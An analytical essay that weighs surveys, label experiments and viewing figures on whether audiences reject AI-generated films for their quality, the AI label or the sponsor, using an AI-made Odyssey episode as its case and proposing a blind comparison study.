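Nolan is the best-known person to argue that the public rejects AI itself. In an interview on 14 July, the French journalist Hugo Travers compared AI to the Trojan horse. Nolan called it "a Trojan horse that everyone knows the Greeks are inside" and added that the horse was made of glass, according to Dawn's *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026). He said he had never seen the public so completely reject a technology that was advancing so fast and had been embraced so eagerly by business.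 Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan* reports that he told the news agency AFP much the same.

Nolan's evidence is that people his children's age immediately call AI videos online "AI slop". He considers this reaction healthy because he thinks people should be sceptical of new technology and of the motives of those who offer it. Lindsay (2026), in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*, reports that he also praised the practical ingenuity of two young directors, Kane Parsons and Curry Barker.

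Parsons goes further than Nolan. He told Variety that he would probably make generative AI disappear forever if he could, and that using it "defeats the purpose entirely for me" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). No improvement in video models would answer that objection. But he is talking about making films, and his reason for avoiding the tool may not stop viewers from watching what others make with it.

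Nolan expects AI to produce useful "imaging tools", and rejects only the idea that it will entirely replace human creativity. He also has a professional interest in the question as president of the Directors Guild of America, whose latest contract includes some protections against generative AI, according to Сизов.

His claim about the public is too broad. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that younger audiences have taken to using AI but oppose it in entertainment. "AI slop" also means bad AI content, so someone who calls a bad video "AI slop" wouldn't necessarily reject a good one.

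Cheng's main example shows how hard it is to tell the two objections apart. Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* when an animated scene looked a little off to him. He then realised it was AI-generated and found it "really off-putting". He could have disliked how the scene looked, the use of AI, or both.

### The makers' answer

Runway, a company that sells video models, takes the opposite view. Its *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of AI Media* says, "A good story told with AI is a good story." Runway showed an AI-generated advertisement and three short films to producers, actors, journalists and others in the business, and reported that everyone thought the films worked. One of them, *The Rogue*, is a ten-minute story about two boys in danger at sea, which one person made in three weeks.

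This is weak evidence, because Runway doesn't say how many people watched and had no comparison group. The advertisement, for an imaginary brand of watch, is more interesting. Runway says it had more than 100 million views on Instagram within 48 hours, and that large accounts reposted it without mentioning AI. Many viewers evidently didn't mind what they saw, but if they didn't know that AI had made it, they couldn't have rejected it for that reason.

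Some people who know that films are AI-made change their minds about them. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, expected slop at an AI film festival but was surprised by how much humanity she saw (Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*).

The makers can also point to what people say they want from a film. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,114 American adults what mattered most in how much they liked a movie, and 67% chose the story, 16% the acting and only 3% the visuals (*Race and Film/TV Casting*, 2026). But YouGov didn't ask them about AI, and they may care about the story partly because they assume a person is telling it.

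### Experiments with labels

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label by showing two groups the same work and telling only one group that AI made it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a complete AI-generated drama. The closest evidence comes from studies of film ideas and other kinds of video.

ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar* describes an experiment in which 500 people judged AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, director, cast, genre, rating and running time. The half who knew that AI had come up with the ideas expected to enjoy the films about as much as the other half did, and were about as likely to want to watch them. However, the pitches implied human directors and actors, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept a film full of generated people.

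*How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* varied a video's AI label and its quality. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share it. Authenticity also means something different in a drama, where viewers don't expect footage of the real Odysseus.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that people's willingness to share a social media post was 0.04 standard deviations lower when it had an "AI-Generated" label, and their willingness to like it was 0.02 lower. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of answers around the average.) The uncertainty range for sharing runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, so a large effect is unlikely. However, participants only stated their intentions about single posts, which takes less commitment than spending an evening watching a film.

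*PaperTok* (2026) asked people about videos made with AI to explain scientific research. Of 100 audience members, 55 said knowing the videos were AI-generated had no effect on their opinion and 36 said it lowered their trust. Among 18 researchers, 12 trusted the videos less. People can be wrong about what influenced them, and trust matters more in a science video than in an epic.

*What's Behind the Magic?* (2025) found some evidence of a penalty for AI-generated visuals at a live dance performance. Audience members who learned about the AI only after filling in the survey rated the visuals' artistic merit higher than those told before the show. But advance information also changed some ratings of a version without AI, where people told beforehand found the visuals more distracting. Part of the difference may therefore come from drawing attention to the visuals.

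Older experiments with pictures and text found clearer penalties, though not everywhere:

- Messingschlager and Appel (2022) told some readers that AI had written a short story. With 325 participants, this made readers less absorbed in a piece of contemporary fiction. A second experiment, with 489, found the same for contemporary fiction but no difference for science fiction.
- In May 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues had 260 American adults read script stories. They enjoyed identical content more when they thought that a person had written it, the Institute for Public Relations reports.
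- In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, about 90 people rated the same artworks. The average was 5.12 for those who thought that people had made them and 4.47 for those who thought that AI had.

The paper on artworks gives that last difference as 0.22 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads it reports imply about 0.73. If 0.73 is right, the label alone would lower ratings substantially, and a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 70% of the time.

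*Know Your Author* (2026), the newest of the text studies, tested readers' reactions to two short, uplifting stories written by an AI system. Average ratings barely differed whether the stories were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a person, or unlabelled, though the study was too small to detect a slight penalty for the AI label. Readers who already disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with that label, while those who liked AI made little or no distinction.

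Readers also thought the stories labelled as AI had taken less time to write, and they enjoyed a story more when they thought it had taken longer. If film viewers think the same way, the full breakdown offered in the *Odyssey* announcement might have won the episode some sympathy by showing how much work people had put in.

In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people judging unlabelled pictures tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whatever the real source. The study can't establish whether liking a picture made people think a person had made it, or thinking so made them like it. If liking comes first, good AI films may do little for AI's reputation, because viewers will tend to credit unlabelled ones to people and recognise mostly the bad ones as AI-made.

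These results fit better with some people penalizing AI-made work heavily, and others slightly or not at all, than with the public rejecting all of it. The penalty may also be bigger for art than for everyday posts. Any estimate of its size for a seven-minute drama would be a guess.

### What people tell pollsters

The most detailed survey is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), which covered 1,106 American adults from 2 to 5 October, with a margin of error of four points. Respondents judged whether various uses of AI by film-makers were "acceptable or unacceptable".

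| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 32% |
| Generating a narrator's voice | 42% | 39% | 57% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 55% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 67% |
| An entire film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 77% |
| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% | 76% |
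| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% | 84% |

Most people accept AI effects, but most object to AI actors. Their view of wholly generated films depends heavily on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked about replacing all the actors, 75% objected, but only 42% objected to a film with all its visuals and sound generated from a human script, which would have no actors on screen either. Mentioning the script makes people think of a writer, while mentioning replacement makes them think of actors losing their jobs. Nobody outside the production knows who wrote the *Odyssey* episode, so its place in this table is unclear.

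Viewers may still watch something they find unacceptable. YouGov asked separately whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would "increase or decrease your interest in watching it". Interest would fall for 53% of respondents, rise for 6% and stay the same for 26%, while 15% weren't sure. The question was about one AI-generated character among real actors, so the results don't measure interest in an *Odyssey* where every character is generated.

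Béchard and Kreiman came closer to isolating the effect of the AI label in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*. They asked 150 Americans to name a favourite work of art, then asked how they would feel if they discovered it was "entirely created by artificial intelligence". More than 62% said they would like it less, and 32% said their feelings wouldn't change. The discovery doesn't change the work's quality, so the majority was objecting to its origin. But the sample was small, and people were predicting their feelings about something they already loved.

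The same people were more open to AI when a person was in charge. When asked whether people who use AI to make art are artists, 13% said yes, and another 42% said yes if the person gave the AI significant guidance. Walker's work as director might count as significant guidance to that 42%, if they knew about it.

Young people's views also differ by age, which complicates Nolan's claim about them. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) found that Americans aged 13 to 17 were more often attracted than put off by every type of AI-assisted media. Those aged 18 to 24 were far more negative, and the two groups differed by 58 points on AI-scripted films and television. People aged 55 and over were the most negative. In YouGov's survey, however, older respondents were the most tolerant of a generated film with a human script. The two surveys may disagree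 because Luminate asked about interest and YouGov asked about acceptability.

Luminate's earlier *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) matches YouGov's findings on effects and actors. People comfortable with AI visual effects outnumbered those uncomfortable by ten points, and replacing performers caused the most discomfort. Neither Luminate article gives a sample size.

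The research firm NRG found that nearly two-thirds of its Gen Z respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, though 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a larger share than among millennials or Generation X (Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, a Russian report of the survey). In another NRG survey, reported by TheWrap, 56% of people said that AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7% said they already were. The 56% may be predicting quality, and a convincing performance could change some of their minds.

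The episode also advertises Grok Imagine, and many people dislike AI advertising too. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 49% of Americans had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements, and 19% had a positive view (Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*). Among those aged 18 to 29, 66% had a negative view, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope*.

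### What people watch

Viewing figures suggest much less resistance to AI than the surveys do. Stuff reports that AI-generated clips of kittens on strange adventures can draw millions of views, and compares them to the earliest films, which audiences watched more for novelty and spectacle than for stories. Chinese AI serials have billions of views. Netflix told shareholders that AI had been used in roughly 300 of its titles in 2026, so its subscribers have probably watched many AI-assisted scenes without noticing.

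The surveys and view counts can both be accurate, because even if most people object to AI-made films, those who don't can still add up to a large audience. The 18% of Americans who accept an entirely AI-generated film amount to more than 40 million adults, enough for a hit. Clicking on a free clip also takes much less commitment than buying a ticket, and many viewers don't know how a clip was made. The millions of views for the *Odyssey* post are a poor guide to acceptance for another reason, which is that some people came to laugh at it.

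The success of Nolan's film doesn't show that viewers reject AI-made films whatever their quality, either. Paul Dergarabedian, a box-office analyst, says fans' willingness to travel long distances for it proves that audiences will pay extra for human craft (Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’*). But he also says that Nolan's name alone makes a film "an automatic must-see", and that Nolan is one of the few directors people cite as their reason for buying a ticket. Fans had another reason to travel, since only 41 cinemas worldwide could show the film in the 70mm format. Nolan's earlier films *The Dark Knight* and *Oppenheimer* were also huge hits, before viewers could choose an AI-generated film instead.

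The box office for Nolan's film shows how many people wanted to see it, with its stars, giant screens and marketing. Hardly any of them chose it over an AI film. The takings would measure demand for AI films only if cinemas had also offered a comparable AI film at the same price and with similar publicity. If Nolan's film had flopped, that would not have been evidence that the public wanted AI films either.

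### Quality, label and sponsor

People who watched the episode on X learned at almost the same time what it looked like, that AI had generated it, and that Musk's company had produced it to keep a promise he made while attacking Nolan. An insulting reply could be a response to any of these.

Journalists also mixed their judgments of the work with their judgments of Musk. Goldberg called the clip that Musk shared in July "absurdly kitschy" while accusing him of an online tantrum over casting. Months before the episode existed, Den of Geek went from Musk's view of himself as a great man to AI's lack of humanity within a few sentences. Both could be right about the work and about Musk, but a reader can't tell how they would have felt about the same clip from an unknown student.

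Several reviewers noticed specific faults, such as lips out of sync with speech, and this is the best evidence that quality mattered. If film viewers are like the readers in *Know Your Author*, the AI label probably mattered more to people who already disliked AI.

No one has measured the effect of Musk's name. His admirers may have judged the episode more kindly than they would have judged a stranger's, and his enemies more harshly. Political sympathy with him may not help the episode much, since 63% of Trump voters in YouGov's survey found an entirely AI-generated film unacceptable, compared with 67% of Harris voters.

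### A blind comparison

An experiment could separate the three by using two films and three introductions. One film would be the released episode, and the other would have real actors performing the same script at the same length. Participants who had never seen the episode would watch one of the two, chosen at random. Before it started, a third would hear nothing about its origin, a third would hear that AI had generated the pictures, and a third would hear that AI had generated them for Elon Musk's company.

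| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The episode against the acted version | The introduction | Quality of the pictures and performances |
| No information against "AI generated the pictures" | The film | The label |
| "AI generated the pictures" against the same words plus Musk's company | The film and the label | The sponsor |

The acted version gives the cleaner test of the label. With the released episode, viewers who are told nothing about how it was made may still guess from the faces that AI made it, and would then judge it as if it had been labelled. Runway's *The Turing Reel* found that 1,043 people could tell real five-second clips from generated ones only 57.1% of the time, but clips of people were easier to spot, and a seven-minute film gives viewers many more chances to notice a mistake. The researchers should ask everyone at the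 end what they thought they had watched. They would also have to tell the participants they had misled that the actors were real.

*From AI labels to trust* used a similar design with a video of five minutes and 24 seconds about a study technique. The study varied whether the video had an AI label and whether its quality was high or low, but the low-quality version was the same video at a lower resolution. Lowering the resolution of the *Odyssey* wouldn't change its dialogue or acting, so a film experiment needs versions that differ in the acting as well.

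The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each side of a comparison needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. An effect of 0.73, as in the experiment with artworks, would take only about 30 on each side. An effect of 0.2 would take 392, or 1,176 people for the three introductions together. Testing whether the label hurts a bad film more than a good one would take about four times as many, because researchers would have to compare one difference with another.

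If the acted version lost most of its appeal when people heard that AI had made it, that would strongly support Nolan's view. If it did equally well under all three introductions and the released episode did badly under all three, the makers would be right that viewers care about the result, but viewers would be rejecting their episode for its quality.
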